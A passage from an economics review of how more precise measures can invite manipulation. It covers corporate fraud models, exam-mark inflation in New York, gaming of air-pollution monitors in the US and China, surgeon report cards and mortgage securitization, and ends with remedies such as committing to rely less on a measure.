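Accurate information can also hurt people by changing what everyone else buys. Bouton and Kirchsteiger, in *Good Rankings are Bad*, show that an unbiased ranking of two goods can leave all consumers worse off. If prices are fixed, the ranking can lead too many people to choose the same good, which hurts them if places are limited or crowding makes the good worse. If prices can change, the ranking may give firms more power to raise them.

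### What sets the manipulation result apart

In the investor model and the one-off test, the agent knows his type and secretly inflates the measure at a cost to himself, which harms the principal by making the measure less useful for telling good types from bad. Prat's fund manager doesn't know his type and can change his decision at no cost, and the problem arises when investors can see what he does. A worker with career concerns also acts secretly and at a cost to himself, but his effort produces something of value, and the principal can lose that effort while learning more about his talent. In the flood example, nobody manipulates the forecast, and it stays accurate.

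"Muddled Information" has all three features of the manipulation result, but its principal must separate two hidden traits, quality and gaming ability. In the investor model, all founders of bad companies face the same costs, and the investor could easily interpret the reports if those founders didn't copy good companies. Precision can therefore do harm in the investor model even when agents of the same quality don't differ in gaming ability.

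Cohn, Rajan and Strobl (2013), in *Credit Ratings*, model a rating agency that screens an asset while the issuer can manipulate the information the agency receives. In some equilibria, more intense screening leads to more manipulation, because passing a tougher screen is worth more to the issuer. The agency may therefore choose not to screen at all, even when more screening would have no direct cost.

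A real reform would have different observable effects under each explanation. If career concerns were the cause, output would fall while the measure became a better guide to talent. In the case Prat describes, experts' decisions would become more alike and succeed less often. If manipulation were the cause, the new measure would predict later quality less well than the old one, especially for agents close to the principal's cutoff.

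## Company accounts: fuller reporting and the reward for fraud

Governments often respond to accounting scandals by making companies report more. The United States did so in the 1930s and again with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Povel, Singh and Winton warn in *Booms, Busts, and Fraud* (2007) that more informative reports can lead to more fraud. The investor in their model has to approve or reject, like the principal in the one-off test, but she can also pay to find out the truth.

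### When it pays to falsify a report

A firm asks an investor for money, and the investor sees a public report that is either good or poor. Good firms are more likely to produce a good report, but luck also affects the result. The manager of a bad firm can falsify the accounts, at some cost to himself, to raise the chance of a good report. He wants the money whatever the firm's prospects, because he benefits from running it. After seeing the report, the investor can reject the firm, fund it, or pay for an investigation that reveals whether it is good or bad.

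In an invented example, she gains 1 by funding a good firm and loses 1 by funding a bad one, and an investigation costs her 0.2. A good firm produces a good report 80% of the time and an honest bad firm 20% of the time. Falsifying costs the manager 0.1 and raises a bad firm's chance to 50%, and funding is worth 1 to him. The article's formulas then give this behavior:

| Share of firms that are good | What the investor does after a good report | What she does after a poor report | Share of bad firms that falsify |
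|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | Investigates (rejects if under 6%) | Rejects | None |
| 50–71% | Funds a third without checking, investigates the rest | Investigates | Rises from 0% to 100% |
| 71–91% | Funds without checking | Investigates | All |
| 91–94% | Funds without checking | Funds two thirds without checking, investigates the rest | Falls from 100% to 0% |
| Over 94% | Funds without checking | Funds without checking | None |

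When few firms are good, a good report doesn't convince the investor. She investigates anyway, so a false report gains the manager nothing. When almost all firms are good, she funds even those with poor reports, so managers don't need to falsify them. Managers gain from fraud when the share of good firms is between these extremes, because a good report can then get a firm funded without an investigation and a poor report is less likely to.

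The average firm in this example is worth funding once more than half of all firms are good, so all the fraud happens in good times. If an investigation cost more than 0.5, the investor would never pay for one, and fraud would instead occur whenever between 20% and 80% of firms were good. It would be most common in what Povel and colleagues call "so-so" times, when the average firm roughly breaks even.

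They use the same logic to explain why so many frauds come to light after a boom. Suppose all bad firms falsify their reports, and everyone believes that 85% of firms are good. The investor then expects 15% of firms to falsify. If the economy has already turned and only 40% of firms are good, 60% are falsifying. Even the managers who falsify don't know how many others are doing it. Given what she knew, the investor was right not to check good reports, so a wave of fraud doesn't prove that investors were careless.

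Povel and colleagues also let good firms falsify their reports, which the investor model rules out. When investigations are cheap, good firms do so only in poor times, because they would rather be investigated than rejected. Their fraud makes the report more informative because it widens the gap between good and bad firms.

### Cheaper investigations and more precise reports

Let q be the share of firms that are good, L the investor's loss on a bad firm and m the cost of an investigation. A good firm gets a good report with probability g and an honest bad firm with probability b. Falsifying adds d to the bad firm's chance. While the investor is still wary of good reports, as in the 50–71% range of the example, the share of bad firms that falsify is

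[q/(1 − q) × m/(L − m) × g − b] / d.

When she is optimistic enough to fund some firms with poor reports, as in the 91–94% range, the share is

[1 − b − q/(1 − q) × m/(L − m) × (1 − g)] / d.

Cheaper investigations (a lower m) therefore reduce fraud when the investor is wary and increase it when she is optimistic. In the example, fraud occurs when 50–94% of firms are good, and halving the cost to 0.1 shifts that range to 69–97%. Fraud then disappears if 60% of firms are good, but if 95% are good, the share of bad firms that falsify rises from none to all. This is because the investor didn't check firms with poor reports at the old cost but now does, which makes a poor report dangerous for a bad firm.

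She is nevertheless slightly better off, although the change would look very harmful if judged only by the number of frauds. She used to fund every bad firm, and now she funds only half, because the other half fail to get a good report even after falsifying.

A more precise report has a higher g, a lower b, or both, and either change raises both expressions. The article's formal result about disclosure is that greater precision increases the share of bad firms that falsify, except where all of them already do, and widens the range of business conditions in which fraud occurs. If good firms' chance of a good report rises from 80% to 85%, and honest bad firms' chance falls from 20% to 15%, the share of bad firms that falsify rises from 33% to 56% when 60% of firms are good. With the more precise reports, fraud occurs whenever between 41% and 96% of firms are good.

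The result assumes that the manager's cost of falsifying a report stays the same and is low enough to make fraud worthwhile in some conditions. It also assumes that a bad firm's falsified report is less likely to be good than a good firm's honest one. Povel and colleagues accept that better disclosure might also make fraud harder to commit, and conclude that disclosure laws can reduce fraud only if they do so directly by making it harder.

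Making fraud moderately harder may not reduce it, because neither formula contains the manager's cost of falsifying a report. If that cost doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 in the example, a wary investor investigates a third of good reports instead of two thirds, and the amount of fraud doesn't change. Fraud stops only when the cost exceeds 0.3, the most the manager can gain by falsifying.

When 60% of firms are good, the investor neither gains nor loses from the extra precision. Her payoff is 0.40 before and after the improvement, the same as if she ignored the reports and investigated every firm. If firms couldn't falsify their reports, the old reports would add 0.032 to her payoff and the new ones 0.054, but fraud cancels the whole gain in both cases.

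But the article's formulas imply that a more precise report never lowers the investor's payoff if other conditions stay the same. Bad firms falsify only up to the point where she is indifferent between relying on the report and not relying on it. In the optimistic range, a higher g can make the report less informative, but the report was already worth nothing to her there. Precision leads to more manipulation in this model, as it does in the investor model, but it doesn't leave the principal worse off. Povel and colleagues find that a bad firm's chance of funding can rise or fall.

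### The test on share offerings

Wang, Winton and Yu (2010), in *Corporate fraud and business conditions*, tested the predicted link between optimism and fraud on American companies that went public from 1995 to 2005. Companies were more likely to commit fraud when investors were optimistic about their industry's prospects, but less likely when investors were extremely optimistic. An earlier draft of the paper had found the same pattern in offerings from 1995 to 2002.

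Winton describes the extreme case in the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* (2013). In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many companies went public with no revenue and often no business plan. Investors were so keen that these companies had no reason to falsify anything. Investors also liked telecoms companies but still wanted to see their accounts, and regulators later found fraud at several of the largest.

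The internet and telecoms industries had already inspired the theory, so the wider sample is better evidence than the contrast between the two industries. Wang, Winton and Yu found that investors' monitoring and executives' short-term pay both played a part, but of these, only monitoring is in Povel and colleagues' model. Any study of this kind also has to allow for undetected fraud, since optimism may affect the chance of discovery as well as the temptation to commit fraud. The test supports the hump-shaped pattern of fraud, but it is about optimism, so it doesn't show that more precise reports increase fraud.

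### More manipulation and more accurate prices

Newspaper coverage gives companies another reason to manipulate what they announce. *A theory of financial media* (Goldman, Martel and Schneemeier, 2022) models a company that is equally likely to have a high or a low value. A manager who knows that the value is low can try to pass off the news as good, whether through an upbeat tone, complicated language or outright fraud.

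Some traders know the true value and ignore the announcement. Others, the readers, learn of the announcement only if a journalist reports it, and don't trade otherwise. The journalist reports it when the expected benefit to her readers exceeds the value of covering something else. Readers know that good news may be false, and they rely on it less when they expect more manipulation.

Without a journalist, nobody would act on the announcement and the manager would have no reason to manipulate it. The table shows the model's solutions for a set of values that Goldman and colleagues use in one of their charts. The journalist's opportunity cost, meaning the value of the other story, varies at random between zero and the maximum shown.

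| Maximum opportunity cost | Low-value companies that announce good news | Chance that good news gets covered | Average squared error of the share price |
|---|---|---|---|
| No journalist | 0% | 0% | 1.33 |
| 0.40 | 15% | 35% | 0.99 |
| 0.22 | 63% | 49% | 0.94 |
| 0.17 | 100% | 61% | 0.95 |

Manipulation increases with each row of the table, but prices in every row are closer to the true value than they would be without a journalist. As the maximum cost falls from 0.40 to 0.22, the share of low-value companies that announce good news quadruples, yet the pricing error shrinks. When the maximum cost falls further to 0.17, the error rises slightly. Goldman and colleagues find that easier coverage can make prices more accurate, but makes them less accurate when the journalist already covers a lot.

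In the last row, every company announces good news, so the announcement contains no information. Prices are still more accurate than they are without a journalist, because coverage brings the readers into the market. These readers can learn something from the share price, and their trades dampen the effect of people who trade for reasons unrelated to the company's value. Part of the benefit of coverage therefore comes from having more traders.

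This makes the model a poor guide to what happens when a report becomes more precise, but it shows why a count of manipulated reports can't measure how much people learn. The same is true in the investor model, where the effective signal-to-noise ratio is ψ(1 − a), so a rise in mimicry, a, lowers this ratio only if it outweighs the rise in ψ. A regulator who sees more fraud after a disclosure reform still has to find out whether investors have become worse at telling good companies from bad ones.

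### How fraud and enforcement respond to each other

Fraud also changes what the authorities do. *Everlasting Fraud* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a manager who can inflate his company's earnings in every period and a regulator who decides how hard to look for fraud. The manager's attempts succeed only some of the time, so they add noise to reported earnings as well as raising them. Investors can allow for the average inflation but not for the noise, and their uncertainty about the company grows while the fraud goes undetected.

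The more uncertain investors are about current earnings, the more weight they give the next report. If their uncertainty before the report and the noise in the report both have a variance of 1, they give the report a weight of one half. If the variance of their uncertainty rises to 3, the weight rises to three quarters, so another false report becomes more rewarding. For the same reason, a worker whose talent is unknown has a strong incentive to impress employers.

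The regulator wants investors to be well informed, and she gains more from catching a company when their uncertainty is high. She therefore leaves companies with little accumulated fraud mostly alone and investigates more as it builds up, until inflating earnings becomes less attractive. If she catches the company, investors learn its true earnings, their uncertainty disappears, and the next false report is worth less to the manager. She then investigates less, and the cycle begins again. Fang and colleagues call this a "cat-and-mouse" equilibrium.

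With three companies, she concentrates on the worst offender, which emboldens the other two. Once she has caught the worst, she turns to the next. This "whack-a-mole" enforcement holds back the worst offender while the others catch up, so their levels of fraud converge and produce a wave of fraud.

Fang and colleagues fitted the model to American data from 1999 to 2017. Each quarter, fraud was detected at only about 0.7% of the companies with the least uncertainty and 0.9% of the rest. When detected, the accumulated fraud averaged 11% of the company's total assets. The estimates imply that penalties were almost three times the size of the detected fraud, and that looking for fraud cost the regulator fairly little. Fraud persisted anyway, because looking for small frauds isn't worth even a small cost. After a detection, the companies' levels of fraud converged again within about six quarters.

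The model was partly a response to a historical study by Hail, Tahoun and Wang, who counted mentions of scandals and regulators in the business news of 24 countries from 1800 to 2015. Scandals tended to come before regulation, which in turn tended to come before further scandals. Fang and colleagues argue that theories based on growth prospects, including the one by Povel and colleagues, can't explain this pattern, or why waves of fraud occur in busts as well as booms. Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation. New regulators may uncover frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and news counts can't distinguish this from an increase in fraud.

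### Theranos, Luckin Coffee and WeWork

Ekmekci and colleagues mention Theranos, Luckin Coffee and WeWork, which reported impressive figures shortly before investors withdrew, consistent with the rise their model predicts. The three companies produced those figures in very different ways.

Theranos said it could run a full range of blood tests on a few drops from a finger. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused it of raising more than $700 million by deceiving investors. According to the SEC's *Elizabeth Holmes, et al. and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani* (2018), the company claimed it would earn more than $100 million in revenue in 2014 but earned little more than $100,000. RAPS (2018), citing the complaint, reports that Holmes, the founder, gave a potential investor a revenue figure of $108 million for 2014 and forecasts of $240 million and $750 million for the next two years. Theranos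 and Holmes settled the SEC's case without admitting or denying the allegations. A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022.

An investor who had seen the company's books would have known at once that a figure a thousand times too high was false. This is closer to the model of Povel and colleagues, where the investor can trust a report or pay to check it, than to the investor model, where the investor learns gradually from a noisy measure that someone may have nudged upwards.

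Luckin, a Chinese coffee chain, mixed invented sales with real ones. The SEC's *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty* (2020) describes more than $300 million of fabricated sales between April 2019 and January 2020. The SEC alleged that Luckin overstated its revenue by about 28% in the period ending June 2019 and by 45% in the period ending September 2019. If those percentages are relative to true revenue, the false share of reported revenue rose from 22% to 31%. Luckin raised more than $864 million from investors during the fraud. It settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

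Luckin's shops were real. The company opened its first in January 2018 and had 4,507 within about two years, according to Daily Coffee News' *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million* (2020). The rising share of false sales resembles the increase in manipulation that the investor model predicts as suspicion grows, but there are only two observations, and neither measures how suspicious investors were. The case also differs from the model because the fraud was discovered during the annual audit. In the model, no audit ever establishes whether there is fraud, and the investor withdraws when a run of disappointing results has reduced her trust.

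WeWork, which rented out shared offices, grew quickly at great expense. Its 2019 share prospectus shows that revenue doubled from $764 million in the first half of 2018 to $1,535 million in the first half of 2019, while spending on sales and marketing rose from $140 million to $320 million. The prospectus also shows operating losses of 89% of revenue in both periods, so losses doubled too, to about $1.4 billion. City A.M.'s *We burn cash* lists net losses of $0.4 billion in 2016, $0.9 billion in 2017 and $1.9 billion in 2018.

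*What WeWork's IPO Prospectus Tells Us About Its Business* (Marinova, 2019) notes that investors had valued WeWork at $47 billion in January 2019. The company withdrew its offering the month after it published the prospectus. Growth bought at a loss is costly, like manipulation in the investor model, but the prospectus reported both the growth and its cost, so readers could work out that sales were rising no faster than losses. Such spending hides a company's type only if investors can't tell how much of the growth came from the spending, or whether the customers would stay without it.

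Ekmekci and colleagues chose these companies because they got into trouble, and almost any warning sign can look convincing in a list of such companies. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 start-ups collapse, and that 30% report a surge in growth at some point, both among those that collapse and among those that survive. Then 30 start-ups would collapse after a surge, but 270 that reported one would survive. Knowing about a surge would not help an investor judge the risk of collapse.

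Larger samples provide evidence on parts of the prediction. Hoberg and Lewis (2015), in *Do Fraudulent Firms Produce Abnormal Disclosure?*, compared the wording of annual reports from fraudulent companies and similar companies. Managers who committed fraud played up good performance and gave fewer details about where it came from. The abnormal wording also helped to predict fraud in companies outside the sample used to identify it. The study covered fraud rather than failure, so although it shows that false reports tend to boast, a boastful report doesn't have to come just before investors leave.

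Fang and colleagues' results come closer to the hump-shaped pattern of manipulation. They measured investors' uncertainty by the size of the share-price swings that option prices imply. The amount of fraud in a quarter was largest at intermediate levels of uncertainty, and uncertainty dropped sharply when companies corrected their accounts. Manipulation in the investor model also peaks in the middle, but the scale there is the investor's belief that the company is bad. That differs from the uncertainty Fang and colleagues measured, because investors can be uncertain about how much even a sound company will earn.

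## School tests, pollution monitors, hospital ratings and loan scores

Company fraud enters the statistics only when someone catches it. Researchers can often measure the gaming of exam marks or air-pollution readings more directly, because they have a second figure that nobody had any reason to distort, such as a satellite measurement. In five well-studied cases, they could also see how people behaved when the rules or incentives differed. These differences usually affected the stakes, or how hard or risky manipulation was, as well as noise.

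### Gaming close to the pass mark

High school students in New York State have to pass Regents examinations in five core subjects to graduate. Between 2004 and 2010, they needed 65 out of 100 in each for the standard diploma, and 55 for a lesser one that the state was phasing out. Teachers at the student's own school marked the exams.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied 1.6 million of these exams in New York City. If teachers mark honestly, the number of students at each mark should form a smooth curve. They fitted a curve to the marks not close to 55 or 65, and used it to estimate how many students should have scored just below each pass mark. Far fewer did, and there was a similar surplus at or just above each pass mark. By this estimate, teachers inflated the marks on about 6% of the exams, including 44% of those that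 would otherwise have fallen just short. History students were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Education.

State rules required different teachers to re-mark maths and science papers that scored between 60 and 64, to make sure the marks were accurate. Honest re-marking would have lowered some marks as well as raising others, and would have taken some well past 65. Instead, almost all of the surplus in these subjects was at exactly 55 and 65.

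Pressure on schools doesn't seem to explain the inflation. Teachers inflated 60% of borderline marks in 2001–02, before the federal government and the city began to judge schools by their exam results, and 42% in 2008–10, when both were doing so. A randomized experiment offered some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included Regents pass rates. Teachers in those schools inflated 41% of borderline marks, compared with 44% in the others. Dee and colleagues think that teachers mainly wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. The students' own stakes seem to have mattered, since manipulation at 55 declined as that mark stopped counting towards a diploma.

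American counties also have to meet a threshold for air pollution. If particle levels exceed national limits, local factories face stricter rules and the federal government can withhold money for roads. Many monitoring sites sample the air only one day in six, because staff have to collect the filters and send them to a laboratory. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the sampling dates before the year begins.

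Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure pollution on the other five days. Near 1,193 monitoring sites, particle pollution between 2001 and 2013 was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. Neither weather nor the working week follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the likely cause. The difference disappeared when a site closed. Zou also found no difference near more than 800 sites that mostly followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit, so a high reading carried no penalty.

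When monitoring sites closed, pollution rose on the days that had been monitored and hardly changed on other days. Counties had therefore been cutting pollution on monitored days, rather than simply moving it to other days. The air was cleaner on the one day in six that was monitored, so the readings understated average pollution.

The cuts were concentrated in places at risk of breaking the rules. The gap exceeded 7% after months in which fine-particle pollution averaged more than the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic meter, and was close to zero when the air was well within the limit. If pollution is 7% higher on the five days out of six that are not recorded, the true average is about 5.8% above the recorded one. A county with this gap all year could record an average of 14.6, within the limit, when its true average was 15.5, assuming that pollution at ground level followed the satellite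 figures.

Zou suspects that local governments helped to coordinate the many polluters in a county. On days with bad air, these governments can issue public warnings that urge people to drive less and save energy, and they were about 10% more likely to do so on monitored days. Some may also have avoided taking readings. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) checked more than 1,300 monitors for shutdowns that coincided with a county's own air-quality alerts, and found clusters of monitors with suspicious shutdowns in 14 metropolitan areas.

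The exam marks and the air readings fit the models' prediction that manipulation is strongest near the principal's cutoff. But neither shows whether a less noisy measure would have led to more manipulation.

### When falsifying results becomes harder

The inflation of Regents marks ended quickly after newspapers exposed it in February 2011. In June 2010, teachers inflated 62% to 73% of the marks that would have fallen just short of 65, which by then was the only pass mark that counted for most students. The state banned re-marking in all subjects in 2011, and the share fell to 13% to 17%. In June 2012, about half of the city's high schools sent papers to central locations, where teachers from other schools marked them. Manipulation practically vanished in those schools and stayed at 12% in the rest. It had disappeared from all the schools by June 2013, when they all used central marking.

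Passing was still as valuable to students as before, but teachers could no longer help them pass. The ban stopped teachers from going back to a paper once they knew its total was just too low, and under central marking they no longer marked their own students' papers. The state had introduced re-marking to make scores more accurate, yet a pass became more reliable after re-marking ended. Honest mistakes may have become slightly more common, because nobody was checking borderline papers.

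More reliable marks helped some students and hurt others. Dee and colleagues estimate that an inflated mark raised a student's chance of graduating by 17 percentage points. It also lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for a more advanced diploma by 10 points, probably because students who had to retake an exam learned the basics better.

China's automated air monitors are the clearest case of better measurement producing better information. Local officials could win promotion by meeting central government targets, which came to include cleaner air. Local environmental bureaus collected the pollution readings, and the central government didn't check them. A bureau could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number. Around the beginning of 2013, the government began connecting existing stations to a system that transmitted their readings in real time and raised an alert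 if readings from nearby stations conflicted.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) compared readings of PM10, particles up to 10 micrometers across, just before and just after the switch at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported concentrations jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic meter, or 35% of the average after the switch. Satellite data and instruments at American consulates in five cities showed no jump, so the air had not changed and the bureaus had been underreporting pollution before the switch.

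The new readings were also more informative. They agreed more closely with the satellite data, and the standard deviation of monthly readings rose by about 42%, as one would expect if officials had been understating the worst figures. Greenstone and colleagues used the relationship between readings, satellite data and weather after the switch to estimate the true concentrations before it. Their estimates were on average 29% higher than the reported figures.

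Underreporting varied greatly between cities. Of the 74 cities with complete enough records, 33 showed a statistically significant jump, which exceeded 75 micrograms in 12 of them. The jump tended to be larger where the air was dirtier. Underreporting had therefore made dirty cities look more like clean ones, just as mimicry makes bad companies look more like good ones.

The instruments that measured PM10 stayed the same, so they didn't cause the improvement. The new rules required at least 20 hours of readings for a daily average, up from 12, and 27 days for a monthly average, up from 5. The extra data would have reduced noise, but the rules also made it harder to leave out the worst hours. Greenstone and colleagues found that the stricter requirements could not have produced the jump by themselves. The stakes probably rose at the same time, because the public was paying more attention to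 air quality. The biggest change was that readings became harder to falsify.

Results for other pollutants support this explanation. PM10 determined a city's official air-quality index more than 90% of the time, so officials gained little by falsifying anything else. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6% after the switch, and sulfur dioxide showed no statistically significant change.

The scoring example from the beginning shows how much a higher cost of manipulation can help. Suppose ψ = 2 and bad types close 60% of the gap, so the principal makes the wrong decision 34% of the time. If she halves the noise and manipulation stays the same, her error rate falls to 21%. If she leaves the noise unchanged and makes manipulation so costly that bad types close only 10% of the gap, it falls to 18%. Doing both reduces it to 4%. The Chinese reform is therefore a counterexample to the idea that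 better monitoring always leads to more manipulation, but it doesn't contradict the investor model, which holds the cost of manipulation fixed while the noise falls.

The information also seems to have affected decisions. Online searches for face masks roughly tripled after the switch, and searches for air filters rose by 17–20%, although the government was also publicizing the dangers of pollution at the time. Axbard and Deng (2024) found in *Informed Enforcement* that introducing monitors led local officials to enforce environmental rules against more firms and to choose their targets better, and that pollution fell.

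Manipulation may not stay so difficult. *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, a 2026 conference paper, studies the outside firms that later took over running the stations. Some cities gave related contracts to the firm that operated their monitors, and recorded air pollution dropped noticeably around the signing. Officials aged 58 and older, who had little prospect of promotion, didn't respond this way. If the readings dropped but the pollution itself didn't, officials who still hoped for promotion had found a new way to influence the measure.

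In the United States, sampling the air more often also seems to reduce gaming. Around sites that sampled every third day, Zou found that the gap between monitored and unmonitored days was under 0.3% and not statistically significant. Sampling every third day instead of every sixth makes the recorded average more precise, and would cut the random error by about 30% if each day's pollution were independent of the last. But it also means that a county that wants to look clean has to suppress pollution on about 122 days a year instead of 61. The two groups of sites differed in other ways too, since regulators often sample more frequently where the air is worse. Zou also found signs of gaming at the every-third-day sites that were far from a daily monitor.

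### Choosing easier patients and weaker borrowers

In December 1990, New York began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Analysts adjusted the rates for how ill the patients had been, but a surgeon who has examined a patient usually knows more than is in the records. Surgeons can therefore improve their ratings, without falsifying anything, by turning away patients who are sicker than they look on paper.

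Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) point out in *Is More Information Better?* that surgeons might avoid very ill patients even if ratings were adjusted correctly, on average, for how ill patients are. Results for very ill patients are harder to predict, and a few unlucky deaths could ruin a surgeon's reputation. A more precise adjustment would weaken this motive, so less noise could reduce gaming in this case.

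A weak surgeon has a further reason to prefer healthier patients, because skill matters less when the operation is easy. Suppose a good surgeon loses 2% of healthier patients and 6% of sicker ones, while a weak surgeon loses 2.5% and 12%. If both operate on 200 patients a year and half are sicker, their expected death rates differ by 3.25 percentage points. The standard deviation of the weak surgeon's rate is about 1.8 points, so the difference is fairly easy to see. If he instead operates on 200 healthier patients and is compared with the good surgeon on that group alone, the expected difference is half a point and the standard deviation is 1.1 points, so the signal-to-noise ratio falls from 1.8 to about 0.45.

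Dranove and colleagues examined Medicare records of elderly patients nationwide from 1987 to 1994, and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with those in other states. They measured how ill patients were by how much hospital care they had needed in the previous year. Besides bypass patients, they studied everyone who came to hospital with a heart attack, because hospitals have little say over who arrives in an emergency.

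After the report cards appeared, bypass patients in the two states were between 3.7% and 5.3% less ill than the trend elsewhere implied. Heart attack patients showed no such decline in illness. They became more likely to have a bypass, but the extra operations went entirely to those who hadn't been in hospital the year before. Among those who had, readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, compared with a rate of 9.4% for all heart attack patients. In an earlier survey by other researchers, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

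Under the policy, deaths within a year of a bypass fell by about one percentage point relative to other states. Dranove and colleagues attributed the fall to the choice of healthier patients for surgery, whereas earlier studies had taken similar figures as proof of better surgery. Among all heart attack patients, including those who had no bypass, deaths didn't fall and may have risen slightly.

The report cards seem to have helped patients find hospitals suited to their needs. Very ill heart attack patients became more likely to be at teaching hospitals, and each hospital's heart attack patients became more alike. The study doesn't measure how well the ratings identified good surgeons, so it can't show how much less informative patient selection made them. It also covers at most the first four years, before weak surgeons had much time to improve or leave.

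Mortgage lenders can also affect a measure by choosing whom they lend to. In a securitization, a lender bundles loans and sells investors the right to the repayments. The investors see what the lender reports, such as each borrower's credit score, but not everything a loan officer learns by talking to the borrower. A lender has good reason to use this unreported information when it keeps a loan, but when it plans to sell the loan, it gains more from figures that look good to investors.

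Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, studied securitized subprime mortgages (home loans to people with weak credit records) issued between 1997 and 2006. As lenders sold more of their loans, they came to set interest rates using only the information they reported to investors. A statistical model that had predicted defaults when lenders sold few loans then underestimated them. The errors were systematic and occurred among borrowers for whom unreported information was especially valuable.

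An invented example shows why such a model fails. Suppose half the applicants with a given credit score have secure jobs and default 10% of the time, while the other half have insecure jobs and default 30% of the time. A careful lender accepts everyone with a secure job and a fifth of those without, so 13% of its borrowers default. A model fitted to these loans will predict a 13% default rate. If lenders stop asking about job security and accept everyone, the actual rate rises to 20%. The credit score is as accurate as before, but the people with that score who get loans are now riskier on average.

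Goodhart's money-demand relationship broke down in much the same way. In the mortgage case, this could happen without any change in the noise in the reported figures, because securitization raised the reward for loans that looked good on paper and reduced what a lender lost by ignoring unreported information. Other changes in the housing market over the same years could have caused unexpected defaults among all kinds of borrowers. Errors concentrated among borrowers for whom unreported information matters are better evidence that lenders' behavior was responsible. Rajan and colleagues warn that lenders could undermine regulations based on such models in the same way.

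### What the cases can establish about precision

These five cases provide good evidence of gaming, but they don't isolate the effect of precision. Manipulation decreased when Chinese and American regulators collected more data and also made manipulation harder. Surgeons and mortgage lenders distorted their measures more when the rewards for looking good increased. None of the cases tests the prediction that removing noise can do harm when the stakes and the difficulty of manipulation stay the same.

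Dranove and colleagues came closest to comparing measures of different precision. New York and Pennsylvania used detailed clinical information for their report cards. California and Wisconsin used ordinary hospital discharge records, which are noisier, and showed no robust evidence that surgeons were selecting patients. This result is consistent with less precise measures discouraging gaming, but it could also have other explanations. California and Wisconsin rated hospitals by illness instead of by operation, and a hospital can refuse to do a planned bypass much more easily than it can turn away someone having a heart attack. California's report card also took effect only in 1994, the last year of the data.

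A better test would change only the noise. A school system could randomly assign schools to have one, two or four outside examiners mark each essay, and tell students well in advance. The pass mark, the value of passing and the security of the marking would have to be the same at every school. Researchers could then compare how much students crammed and how well their marks predicted later results. Laboratory experiments have already varied noise directly, but only with small stakes.

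| Case | Noise | Stakes | Cost of manipulation | What happened to information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regents exams: end of re-marking and local marking | Little change | Little change | Rose sharply | Marks near 65 became more reliable |
| US air monitors: sampling every third day instead of every sixth | Lower | Same legal limits | Higher | Smaller gap between monitored and unmonitored days |
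| Chinese air monitors: automation | Fell somewhat | Probably rose | Rose sharply | Readings matched satellite data better |
| Bypass surgery: public report cards | New public measure | Rose | Little change | Patients found more suitable hospitals, but selection distorted death rates |
| US mortgages: growth of securitization | No change needed | Rose | Fell | Default model predicted too few defaults |

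## How a principal can recover information

China and New York got better information by making results harder to falsify. A principal who can't do that can still rely on a measure less, raise the pass mark, blur the measure or hide her decision rule. Most of these remedies work only if agents believe, before they act, that she will later pass up information she would like to use or approvals she would like to grant.

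### Relying on the measure less

In the linear gaming model, a principal who keeps adjusting her rule to new data ends up with a reward of β ≈ 0.68 for each point on the measure. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best rule she could commit to has a smaller β.

Suppose she wants each agent's reward to equal his quality, and her loss is the average squared difference between the two. If m and both variances are 1, and quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, her loss is

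(1 − β)² + β⁴.

The first term arises because the principal rewards only a fraction β of each difference in quality. The second comes from gaming. An agent with gaming ability γ adds βγ points to the measure and earns β for each point, so gaming brings him a reward of β²γ. If the principal ignored the measure and treated everyone as average, her loss would be 1.

The loss can also be split into a part that comes from having imperfect information and a part that comes from not making the best use of it.

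| β | Loss from imperfect information | Loss from misusing it | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the measure) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0.200 | 0.113 | 0.313 |
| 0.59 (best with commitment) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.68 (fits its own data) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 1 (expects no gaming) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |

At β = 0.68, the principal makes the best possible use of the data, so the loss from misuse is zero. Small changes near this minimum add little to the loss, so cutting β by 0.01 raises it by only 0.0004. The same cut reduces gaming, which lowers the loss from imperfect information by about 0.006. Economists call this a first-order gain against a second-order loss. Each further cut adds more to the loss from misuse, until at about β = 0.59 another small cut would raise that loss by as much as it lowered the loss from imperfect information.

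When the principal sets β = 0.59, agents game less, which makes the data reliable enough to justify a β of 0.74. To keep β at 0.59, she has to leave useful information unused every time she makes a decision.

Frankel and Kartik show that, when gaming ability is uncorrelated with agent quality, the best β is always at least 79% of the β that fits the data it generates, however easy gaming becomes. The remedy is therefore a moderate discount, which reduces the loss by only 9% in this example. Commitment can help far more when the best gamers tend to be bad agents, which is also when removing noise can do harm in this model.

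Random noise adds β² times its variance to the principal's loss and doesn't affect how much agents game at a given β. A principal who can commit to β therefore always gains when the noise falls, so precision does harm in this model only when she can't commit. In the earlier case, where quality and gaming ability have a correlation of −0.9, reducing the variance of the noise from 0.5 to zero raises her loss from 0.72 to 0.84 without commitment. If she can commit to the best β at each level of noise, the same change lowers her loss from 0.64 to 0.54.

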